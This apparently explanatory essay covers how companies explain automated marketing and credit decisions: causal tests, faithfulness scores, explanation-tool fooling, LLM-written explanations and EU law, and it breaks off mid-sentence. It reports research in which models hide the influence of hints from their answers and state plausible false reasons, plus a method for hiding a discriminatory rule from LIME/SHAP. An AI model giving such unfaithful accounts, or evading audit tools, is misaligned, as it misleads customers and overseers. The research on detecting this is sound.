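Researchers who study neural networks can make the same mistake. They may switch off one part of a network, average the change in the network's output over many test cases, and conclude that their theory is confirmed if the average moves in the expected direction. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* warns that the choice of test cases can make such a result misleading. It is an informal note by a researcher who had run into the problem twice.

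In credit decisions, the error can do harm. Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that people with short employment histories default more often. This may be true, but the bank could say the same to anyone with a short history, including someone it refused because another person's court judgment was on her file. She would have no way to discover the mistake, and might spend a year in the same job trying to fix the wrong problem.

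A bank customer needs to know which data the bank used about her and how they affected the result. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, includes both kinds of information among its six main types of explanation. For a fairness explanation, an organization should show both what it has done to make its decisions generally unbiased and whether it has treated the individual equitably.

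### Did the message work on her?

Suppose the lapsed customer orders dinner two days after the message. Whether the message caused the order depends on what she would have done without it. Even a perfect log can't include that, because she received the message.

Comparing groups does not fill the gap. The app knows that 13 customers in 100 order with the message and 8 in 100 order without it. Very different mixtures of people could produce those figures:

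| Customers who would | If the message puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Order either way | 8 | 0 |
| Order only with the message | 5 | 13 |
| Order only without it | 0 | 8 |
| Not order either way | 87 | 79 |

In the first case, the message caused 5 of the 13 orders that followed it, or 38%. In the second, it caused all 13. A larger trial would measure the 13 and the 8 more precisely, but it would not show which case is closer to the truth. The first seems much more realistic, since few people who want dinner would give it up because of a notification, but the trial cannot confirm that judgment.

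Asking her would not settle this either, because participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were often wrong about what had influenced them. The app could send her no message next week and record what she does, but she will already have seen the earlier message, and next week may differ in other ways.

Companies therefore estimate the effect of a message. Aampe, for example, compares the change in a user's activity with the change among other users. According to *How Aampe's Agents Use Causal Analysis to Measure Impact Amidst External Messaging* (Wheeler, 2025), the agent also allows for what is normal for that user. But if a user ordered dinner because friends came round unexpectedly on a Tuesday, the order could still be wrongly attributed to the message.

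### What the field trials measured

The published evidence that Aampe's system works is also about averages. Abboud and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 6.4 million users of an app that offers ride-hailing and food delivery, among other services. For each of four product features, they measured how many more users completed a transaction or opened an account. The lowest end of the four 99% intervals was a gain of 0.07 percentage points. The highest was 0.48, which is a net gain of only about one user in 208.

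This could be worth a lot to an app with millions of users, but we can learn very little from it about any one of them. Some of the gain may also come from sending more messages, because the treatment group got the agents' notifications on top of the app's usual ones. Abboud and colleagues also matched users who had received at least one message with control-group users who had not, so the result depends partly on how alike the matched users were.

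The 11-month trial by Jeunen and colleagues, with 8.8 million inactive users, is closer to the lapsed customer's case. For the first four months, marketers kept revising the messages and audiences, and users had 0.3% more days with a conversion than the control group (±0.24). For the next seven months, the agents used a fixed library of content, and the gain was 0.2% (±0.27), a range that includes zero. These gains are relative, so 0.3% more than 10 days with an order is 10.03 days.

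Users responded far more visibly to the notifications themselves, opening the app directly from one on 65% more days in the first phase and 57% more in the second. Most of those extra taps evidently did not lead to extra orders. A record that a customer tapped a message and then ordered is therefore weak evidence that the message caused the order.

*Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2026) reports a separate two-month trial at a tax-filing app, also with 6.4 million users, in which the agents' messages led to 21% fewer unsubscribes than rule-based ones. Jeunen and Wheeler describe this reduction as an effect on the population, not an exact estimate for each user, because some users had triggered several unsubscribe events and the records were imprecise.

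Wheeler is right to prefer patterns for judging whether messages work, because that requires comparing many customers. A log can show why the customer got her message, but not what effect such messages have.

### Which explanation to give

The choice should depend first on the stakes. When a decision denies someone a loan or blocks a payment, the company should be able to explain that decision, even if the explanation is expensive to produce and reveals nothing its staff can change. The company should also examine the pattern, because staff can rarely tell from one file whether the system discriminates. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance for the financial industry, calls for detailed records of agents' actions and the factors behind their decisions.

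For an ordinary marketing message, the choice depends more on who is asking. Microsoft's *Local explanations*, a guide for software designers, recommends explaining a specific decision when the user wants to understand it or when rules require it. A customer who asks about her own message should get an answer about that message, which takes a few minutes with a good log. A marketer who asks whether discounts bring in orders needs to see the overall pattern, and a single memorable customer would distract from it.

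An engineer who is still unsure where to look can ask what the answer could change. Wrong records, stale labels and failed deliveries show up in particular decisions, so an engineer who suspects one of these should trace some cases and then count how many others are affected. New messages, different weights or a different reward would affect everyone, so the evidence for changing them has to come from many customers. When a trace ends in an ordinary draw, as the lapsed customer's does, the company can answer her without changing the system.

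A company should also trace some decisions nobody has asked about, because few customers report a discount they were not supposed to get. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, tracing 300 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one example. For a fault that affects one decision in 1,000, the same chance requires about 3,000 traces, so the company will still depend heavily on customers who write in to find rare faults.

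## Check whether an explanation is true

The explanation "She got the new-restaurant message because she is a lapsed coupon user" is false, though it would satisfy many people at the food-delivery app. She has lapsed, she does use coupons, and it sounds reasonable that a new restaurant might tempt her back. But the explanation implies that lapsed coupon users get this message more often than other customers, and they get it less often, 31% of the time compared with 56% for customers overall.

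### Predict other decisions

An explanation should help people predict decisions it was not based on. The lapsed customer's message isn't evidence for this explanation, because someone made up the explanation to fit that message. Among 100 other lapsed coupon users, about 31 would have got the new restaurant, give or take 5. That result would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were above 56%, so even a sample this small is enough to reject the explanation.

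Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a score. An observer predicts a system's decisions on similar cases, once without the explanation and once with it:

score = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it misleads.

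At the food-delivery app, an observer who knows only the overall rate would guess "new restaurant" for everyone and be right 55.7% of the time. One who believes the false explanation might guess the new restaurant for lapsed coupon users and the discount for everyone else, and would be right only 39.7% of the time, a score of −0.36. The correct account, in which both traits favour the discount, raises accuracy to 60.3%. That is the highest accuracy any account of customers' traits can reach, but it scores only 0.10. For a policy that explores, it is therefore better to predict rates for groups of customers and compare them with the logged propensities.

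### Change the feature and rerun the policy

If her traits led to the new-restaurant message, removing them should make the message less likely. When the analyst deletes "uses coupons" from her record and reruns the stored policy, her chance of getting the message rises from 31% to 50%. Deleting the lapse as well raises it to 69%, so the explanation fails this test too.

An explanation can pass the prediction test and still be false. Suppose the system uses the lapsed label and ignores a "no order in 30 days" flag that always matches it. An explanation that cites the flag instead of the label would predict other decisions just as well, yet changing the flag would not change the odds. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the same objection to judging explanations by how well they reproduce a model's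 output, because several explanations can match the output equally well while giving conflicting accounts of how the model works.

The intervention test can also reject a true explanation. Suppose the policy treats a customer as lapsed whenever either the label or the flag is set. If both are set, changing only one has no effect, even though the policy uses both. The analyst should therefore also change related features together, which has the added benefit of not running the policy on combinations of features that no customer could have.

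### Repeat the calculation

An explanation should not depend on details that have nothing to do with the decision. Some versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so an analyst can rerun them with a different seed and compare the results. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, did this 30 times and found that the values stayed close to the originals. Their average similarity was 0.96, on a scale where 1 means the values are in the same proportions to one another. If the top reason changes from run to run, the tool needs more samples. If it changes when the company retrains the model, the features may be too closely related to one another to be ranked.

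The analyst can also vary the baseline. Neither trait raises the lapsed customer's chance of the new restaurant, whether the analyst compares her with the average customer, with customers who have neither trait, or with other lapsed customers. The explanation would also remain false after retraining, as long as the new formula still added something to the discount for each trait.

Testing whether an explanation is stable means explaining the same decision again. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) instead compared explanations for different loan applicants. Income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest. Pratama and Tseng treat this as a sign of instability, but a low income should raise an applicant's risk and a high income should lower it, so the result may only show that the applicants had different incomes.

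If an explanation attributes a message to chance, rerunning the system with new random seeds should sometimes change the message. If "The discount was more likely but lost a random draw" is true, the original seed will reproduce the new-restaurant message, and 1,000 new seeds will produce about 691 discounts, give or take 15. If all 1,000 produced the new-restaurant message, an override or an eligibility rule must have decided it, and the explanation would be false.

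### Plant a rule and see whether the method finds it

These tests check one explanation at a time. To check the method that produces the explanations, an engineer can apply it to a system whose rule is known. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this with artificial data in which only 5 of 20 features affect the result and the other 15 are noise. A method fails if it attributes much of the result to the noise features. The paper repeats the test with four random seeds, each with new data and a newly trained model.

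A model trained on such data may not learn the planted rule, and a method that described the model correctly would then appear to be wrong. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this by building the models by hand. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues train a model but derive the correct explanation from its behaviour. In their test on tables of data, they lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and record how much the model's output changes. For images, they remove a wing or a beak from artificial birds. They include birds with missing parts in the training data so that the model's output does not change merely because such images are new to it. They tested nine common methods, including LIME and versions of SHAP, and found significant limitations.

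The food-delivery company could test its explanation tools on a copy of the system. For example, engineers could add a rule that everyone who uses the app in French gets the message about the new restaurant, then ask a tool to explain some of those messages. They should try the rule both inside the policy and in the eligibility filter that runs before it. A feature-attribution tool can find the rule only if it is in the policy, so testing it only there would lead the company to overestimate what the tool can explain. A tool that finds every simple rule may still fail on a complicated one.

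### Explanations that persuade without informing

People can't be relied on to notice that an explanation is empty. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1978 experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if they were given a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds nothing.

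Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Some participants got real explanations, while others got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Both groups reported similar levels of trust, which were generally higher than in a third group that got no explanation. Four of the ten people in each explanation group chose the salad, compared with none of the ten who got no explanation. The groups were small and all the participants had an IT background, so the results are only suggestive.

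In a larger study, *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured what people learned from explanations. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice case, one group read an empty explanation, for example that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. Another read a useful one, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. The two groups were equally satisfied with the software that gave the explanations. In a later test without help, people who read useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 for those who read empty ones and 2.9 for those who read none. The same team's earlier study, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), found similar results with chess puzzles.

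However, empty explanations do not always win people over. Neither of the team's studies found that they made people significantly more satisfied than no explanation. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. People tended to stick with their own intuition, and those who got bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI.

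A false explanation can do harm even when the decision it explains is right. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people identified the architectural styles of buildings, some with AI help. Those who got correct advice with incorrect explanations did worse when they later did the task alone. Similarly, if the lapsed customer believed she was denied the discount because she used coupons, she might stop using them, which would lower her chance of getting a discount next time.

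A company therefore shouldn't choose its explanations by how well they satisfy customers. If the food-delivery app tested several wordings and kept the one that led to the fewest complaints, it could easily end up with the false one.

### Explanation tools that can be fooled

A company can also mislead an explanation tool on purpose. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 how to do this with LIME and SHAP. Both tools run the model on altered versions of a customer, many of which could not exist, and a program can learn to recognize them. It can then apply a harmless rule to the artificial customers and a discriminatory one to the real ones, so that the tool reports the harmless rule. Pratama and Tseng still list this among the known weaknesses of both tools. Researchers have since studied other methods too. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a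 2026 study by Artelt and colleagues of how tampering with training data affects counterfactual explanations.

A program that applies its discriminatory rule only to records that look real could also pass the intervention test if changing a feature makes the record look artificial. A regulator is safer comparing decisions about similar real customers from different groups, because the program can't switch off the rule for these customers without ceasing to discriminate against them.

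### When a language model describes the records

Companies have started to use language models to write explanations. *Agentic AI for Decision Explainability in CDH*, an article on the software company Pega's user forum, describes a design for a program that answers questions such as "Why didn't this offer show?" CDH is Customer Decision Hub, Pega's system for choosing what to offer each customer. The user enters a customer, a channel and an offer. The program retrieves the records and checks whether the customer qualified for the offer, whether a contact limit blocked it and how it ranked against the others. It then names the main cause in plain language.

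Pega's training exercise *Leveraging GenAI to understand configuration results in Customer Profile Viewer* demonstrates a related feature. A bank has four possible offers for a customer called Troy, and two of them, including a credit card, fail a suitability condition. The software explains this and suggests how to make the card pass. The forum article says that its own design produces an analysis in seconds, but gives no figures on how often the analysis is right.

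In these designs, the language model describes a decision that other software made, so an analyst can check what it writes against the records. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, did this for unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, school classes and law school admissions. They gave five language models the three most influential features in each case, with their SHAP values, and asked for an explanation addressed to the person. Each model explained 400 decisions:

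| Language model | Feature values stated correctly | Direction of influence stated correctly | Explanations with a wrong direction, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 16% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 28% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 64% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the column before it, with three features per explanation. None of the five models was among the strongest when the study appeared, so newer models may do better.

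In 86% of the errors about direction, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements *plausible falsehoods*. "Because she is a lapsed coupon user" is the same kind of mistake. Some errors came from the models' general assumptions. In the promotions data, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, based on the assumption that more experience meant more commitment.

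Other errors appeared when nothing in the data seemed to justify the decision. Two of the models told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". A language model could make the same error with the lapsed customer. Her features favour the discount, and the forum article doesn't list random draws among the things Pega's program evaluates. Without the draws, the model would have no true reason to give for the new restaurant and might invent one.

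Instructions alone don't stop a language model from misstating the reasons for a decision. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four main factors behind a credit decision and the direction of each, along with other information about the applicant and the credit model. They told it to name at least three features and describe how these changed the risk. In the case they audited, the language model reversed three of the four directions. They conclude that the text needs checking after the model writes it.

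*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a way to automate the check. A second language model extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text. The system compares these with the original attributions and returns any errors for correction. The checker occasionally makes mistakes itself. Van den Bulck and colleagues, who used a similar method, reviewed 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

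An accurate explanation can still hide a problem in the records. Lukassen and colleagues had language models explain forecasts of a household's electricity use, then corrupted the inputs, for example by making past winter consumption implausibly low. The explanations correctly described how the corrupted inputs had led to the forecast. Other runs of the same models stood in for human readers and judged whether each forecast was reliable. They spotted 30% of the corrupted cases without the explanation but only 15% with it. Human readers might react differently, but a fluent explanation that repeats a wrong "lapsed" label could make an engineer less likely to question the label.

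In another of their experiments, the written explanation sometimes belonged to a different forecast. The readers' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Neither explanation made their judgments significantly more accurate. (The increase with the wrong explanation was just short of statistical significance.)

### When a language model explains its own decision

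If a language model chooses the message itself, you can also ask it why. Its explanation is harder to check, because no log lists the model's reasons. To test such explanations, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint.

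*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced the answers of models that write out their reasoning first. In 55.4% of cases, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in another 11.8% it appeared in neither. A user who saw only the answer would therefore have missed the hint's influence about two thirds of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that families of models differed greatly in how open they were about hints, but all were less open about hints that applied social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules.

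Researchers disagree about how much these omissions matter. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against searching for keywords, because a model may mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* used keywords, so it may have counted some reasoning as acknowledging a hint when it did not. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may slightly bias the reasoning throughout, with no single step that reveals it. Researchers can look for such a bias by restarting the reasoning many times from different points and counting how often each answer results.

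Models can also be wrong about the features they do mention. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked language models to classify financial cases and say whether each feature had counted for or against the result. Gemma 2 9B's answers matched the measured SHAP values only 50% of the time, or 57% when it also had to give its reasoning. This is probably because models go by what a feature's name suggests instead of how they used the feature.

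The best evidence for these explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. They had 18 language models make and explain yes-or-no decisions, including predictions of how bank customers would respond to a marketing campaign. Other models predicted what each one would decide in a similar case, with at most two features changed. Seeing the explanations gave these predictions between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that its explanations contain some information about its decisions that an outside observer lacks.

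But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

A company can run the same kind of test on a model that chooses its messages. Suppose the model's stated reason for sending a customer the message about a new restaurant is that she had lapsed. Staff can run the model 100 times on her real record and 100 times on a copy without the lapse. If it chooses that message about 31 times with the lapse and 50 times without it, the stated reason is false, because the lapse made the choice less likely.

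## Give the answer to the customer or the regulator

EU law probably gives the lapsed customer no right to an explanation of why she got the new-restaurant message, though it does give that right to a loan applicant whom a bank's software turns down. The difference comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts some decisions that software makes alone.

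In its SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court listed three conditions for Article 22 to apply (CJEU, 2023). There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect her "similarly significantly". The app chose the lapsed customer's message without human involvement, but getting one message instead of another has little effect on her life.

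A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) cites 2017 guidelines in which Europe's data protection authorities said human involvement must be more than "a token review". Where Article 22 applies, a company may let software decide only if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and demand that a human get involved.

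### Marketing that might count

Under the same guidelines, most targeted advertising affects people too little for Article 22 to apply, but there are exceptions. The authorities would consider how intrusive the profiling is, what the person expects, how the ad reaches her and whether the advertiser exploits a weakness it knows about. One example is a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans, takes out a loan and gets deeper into debt. Another is a personalized price so high that it effectively stops someone from buying.

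By this standard, few coupons would qualify. At the home-decor retailer that Baek and colleagues studied, the gap between the smallest and largest discount is $5 on a $50 order. A policy that learned to offer expensive credit to people who had just missed a payment would be much harder to defend, even if it worked the same way. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the policy learns to increase responses and these people might respond most often.

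The lapsed customer has other rights under the GDPR that don't depend on Article 22. She can ask for a copy of her personal data, which should include the "lapsed" label. She can also object to direct marketing, and the app must then stop using her data for it. EU consumer law also requires online sellers to disclose when they have used automated decisions to personalize a price, though they don't have to explain how they calculated the price.

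### Two rulings on credit scores

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes it to lenders. A woman asked for information about her score, and the dispute was over whether the agency had made a decision, since lenders choose whom to accept. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

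The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it lacks the information. Companies that buy their decision software from a supplier could leave customers with the same gap, because they hold only part of the evidence.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) judgment is about what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing.

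An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert would also have given her a list of the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of the result it reached about them. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from it. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand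 which of her data the company used and how.

The judges also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. It suits a credit score with a fixed threshold, but it would be incomplete for a policy with random draws. No change to the lapsed customer's two traits would have got her the discount that day. If a lender used such a policy, the draw would presumably be part of the procedure "actually applied", so the lender would have to mention it.

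A description of the general pattern is therefore not enough for a decision like CK's. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam had previously required only the weights a system gives to factors across all cases, and that an Austrian court had taken a similar view.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. A regulator may therefore see model details that the customer does not, so the company needs records good enough to answer both.

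### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system suspended drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human took part in these decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

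The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, explains that the suspensions were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money from rides. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. According to the EDPB, no court had given a final decision as of October 2026.

*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, calls the fine the second-largest so far under the GDPR. The fine may yet be reduced or annulled. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, cites an analysis of €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines, close to 40% of which courts had annulled or companies were still challenging.

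A better explanation alone would not have made the suspensions lawful, because the authority thought a person should have reviewed them first. The same delivery company may therefore let a learned policy choose messages for its customers, but it needs a legal basis and safeguards before it lets one decide which couriers can work. According to PPC Land, the difference depends on the consequence for the person, not on the technology.

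### The rules in December 2026

Several other laws require explanations, and some have only just taken effect or are about to:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU consumer credit directive | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, a chance to give her view, and a human review | From 20 November 2026 |
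| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, if she believes they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Disputable (see below) |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Since 5 February 2026 |
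| California's rules on automated decision-making | Significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare, but not advertising | Advance notice and, on request, information about the logic and the result | From 1 January 2027 |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Computer-made or computer-assisted decisions that could significantly affect her rights or interests | General information in the privacy policy | From 10 December 2026 |
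| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit and similar decisions | The specific main reasons | Long in force |

None of these would cover the lapsed customer's message.

The credit directive reaches further than Article 22. Górski points out that automated processing only has to be "involved" in the credit check, so the applicant keeps the right even if a bank employee makes the final decision. But a directive works through national laws, which may come late. *Wetgevingstoets concept voor implementatie herziene richtlijn consumentenkrediet* (2026), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' opinion on the Dutch implementing rules, shows that they were still a draft in April 2026.

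It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so lawyers can argue about whether it has applied since August 2026 or has no practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply. This may not matter for credit, because Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that the credit directive does.

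In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the new text would state that a company may let software decide alone even if a human could have made the decision. The original Article 22 still applied in October 2026.

The UK's new articles already allow significant automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. From March to May, the ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance about these articles.

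In the United States, a lender must give an applicant the specific main reasons for a refusal. It may not simply tell her that she failed to reach the required score. But the law doesn't prescribe a method for finding those reasons, and the ranking of closely related features can change when the lender retrains its model.

### What regulators want in an answer

The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explanations in April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of explanation. Companies should give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, that covers the types of data the system may use and how much each factor usually counts. On request, they should also give a person a specific explanation that includes their own data, the weight of each factor in their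 case, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the decision.

The authority recommends layering the explanation to keep it readable. A person first sees the decision, its consequences, her rights and the data that mattered most, and can click through to the rest. Companies should avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court has found too unclear. This is good advice for a specific explanation, because the company should know which data it used. But if its records don't show what caused the decision, it should say so rather than present a guess as fact.

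PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) gives an example of bad wording from the Dutch data protection authority's draft: "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1." The authority would rather the lender tell the applicant that it refused her loan and that the amount she requested had the most impact. That is much clearer, but she still doesn't know how much less she would have had to request to get the loan.

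Checking what the system would have decided with different data can provide that figure, and can also expose discrimination. The draft describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender's software had refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

The authority does not think the available tools solve the problem. It cites a study that found no technique that explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. Companies may therefore have to add information about the context, and they should find out whether they can explain an opaque model's decisions at all before they start using it. In the draft, the authority also rejects a language model's account of itself as a valid explanation. If a model outputs that the square root of 9 is 3 because 3 times 3 is 9, that explains the arithmetic but not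 how the model arrived at the answer.

This is only one regulator's draft. The authority said in a CPDP workshop announcement, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, that it would publish the guidance later in 2026.

### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks technical explanations give applicants the wrong information. Suppose a bank tells a 55-year-old that her age contributed 40% to its refusal. She learns something about the software, but not why the bank thinks her age is a good reason to refuse her. Górski calls this kind of compliance a "regulatory fiction", because the bank meets a formal duty without giving her anything she can use.

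Górski's argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion (the *context of discovery*) and how they defend it (the *context of justification*). A judge has to state the facts, name the relevant law and connect the two with an argument, but doesn't have to describe the mental process behind the decision. If an expert gives evidence, the judge can't simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski wants banks to treat a credit score the same way and show why the data are relevant, how the score fits into the whole procedure and which rules support the result.

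He also draws on his own work with lawyers. When researchers showed them text in which software had highlighted the most influential passages, the lawyers were unsure what to make of it because they were used to facts, evidence and arguments.

Freiesleben and colleagues found that the usual technical explanations rarely give people grounds for overturning a decision, although they think the GDPR already entitles people to some of the evidence they would need. An explanation can also be true without justifying the decision. "You lost a random draw" is an acceptable reason for a food-delivery message, but few people would accept it from a bank that had refused them a mortgage.

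The best reply is that a justification can be convincing even if it has nothing to do with the decision. A bank that refused an applicant because of another person's court judgment could still give her a sound argument for refusal based on her short employment history. The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks, because a bank can check what its software did, but nobody can check a judge's thoughts in the same way.

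This is why the words "actually applied" in the CJEU's ruling matter. The score that Dun & Bradstreet gave CK contradicted the one that had lost her the contract, even though "equal weighting" sounded like a reasonable principle. The court held that the company must explain how it obtained the actual profiling result, and that her right includes an explanation of why the two results differed.

The disagreement is smaller than Górski's title suggests, since he wants a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation. A bank can provide both by first establishing from its records which factors decided the case and then defending those factors. Górski suggests that language models could produce justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, but warns that they sometimes invent facts. The order is therefore important if a language model writes the text, because without the technical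 account nobody could tell whether a well-argued letter was about the decision the bank actually made.

### What companies tell people unprompted

Notices such as "Why am I seeing this ad?" explain marketing decisions to many people who haven't asked for an explanation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger online platforms to show, with each ad, the main criteria used to decide who sees it. These notices reach far more people than formal requests do, so their accuracy matters even though each decision is trivial.

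*Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou et al., 2018) tested the notices on Facebook. The researchers bought ads themselves so that they could compare the characteristics they had targeted with those listed in the notices. The notices were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basics such as age and location, they showed at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had chosen, and Facebook seemed to pick the one shared by the most users. An advertiser could therefore target people with a sensitive interest, add a characteristic that almost everyone shares, and have the notice mention only the added one.

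Facebook has since changed its notices, and advertisers now often leave the choice of audience to the platform's learned system. Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why Am I Still Seeing This*, studied what this means for users of Meta, Facebook's parent company. They randomly assigned participants to ask for fewer ads about either parenting or weight control, then collected the participants' ads and notices. The request did not significantly reduce the number of ads on those topics, and the notices did not explain why the ads kept coming. Most notices for local ads did not mention location.

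Castleman and Korolova suspect the learned targeting is responsible, because Meta has not yet built explanations for it. In 2018 a notice could at least have listed everything the advertiser had chosen. If the advertiser chooses almost nothing, even a complete list of its choices leaves out most of why a person saw the ad. The food-delivery app would have the same problem if it showed customers only the eligibility rules its marketers had written.

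### Three answers for the lapsed customer

Suppose the lapsed customer writes to the app and asks why it sent her news of a restaurant when her neighbour got a discount. An employee who had seen only her profile might reply:

> You got this message because you haven't ordered for a while and you like to use coupons.

Both facts are correct, but the "because" is false, since her traits made this message less likely.

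A cautious lawyer might prefer:

> We use an automated system and information about your activity to choose the messages we send you.

This reply is true, but the app could have sent it even if she had got the discount, and she can't use it to find a mistake in her record or decide whether to object.

An employee with the log could write:

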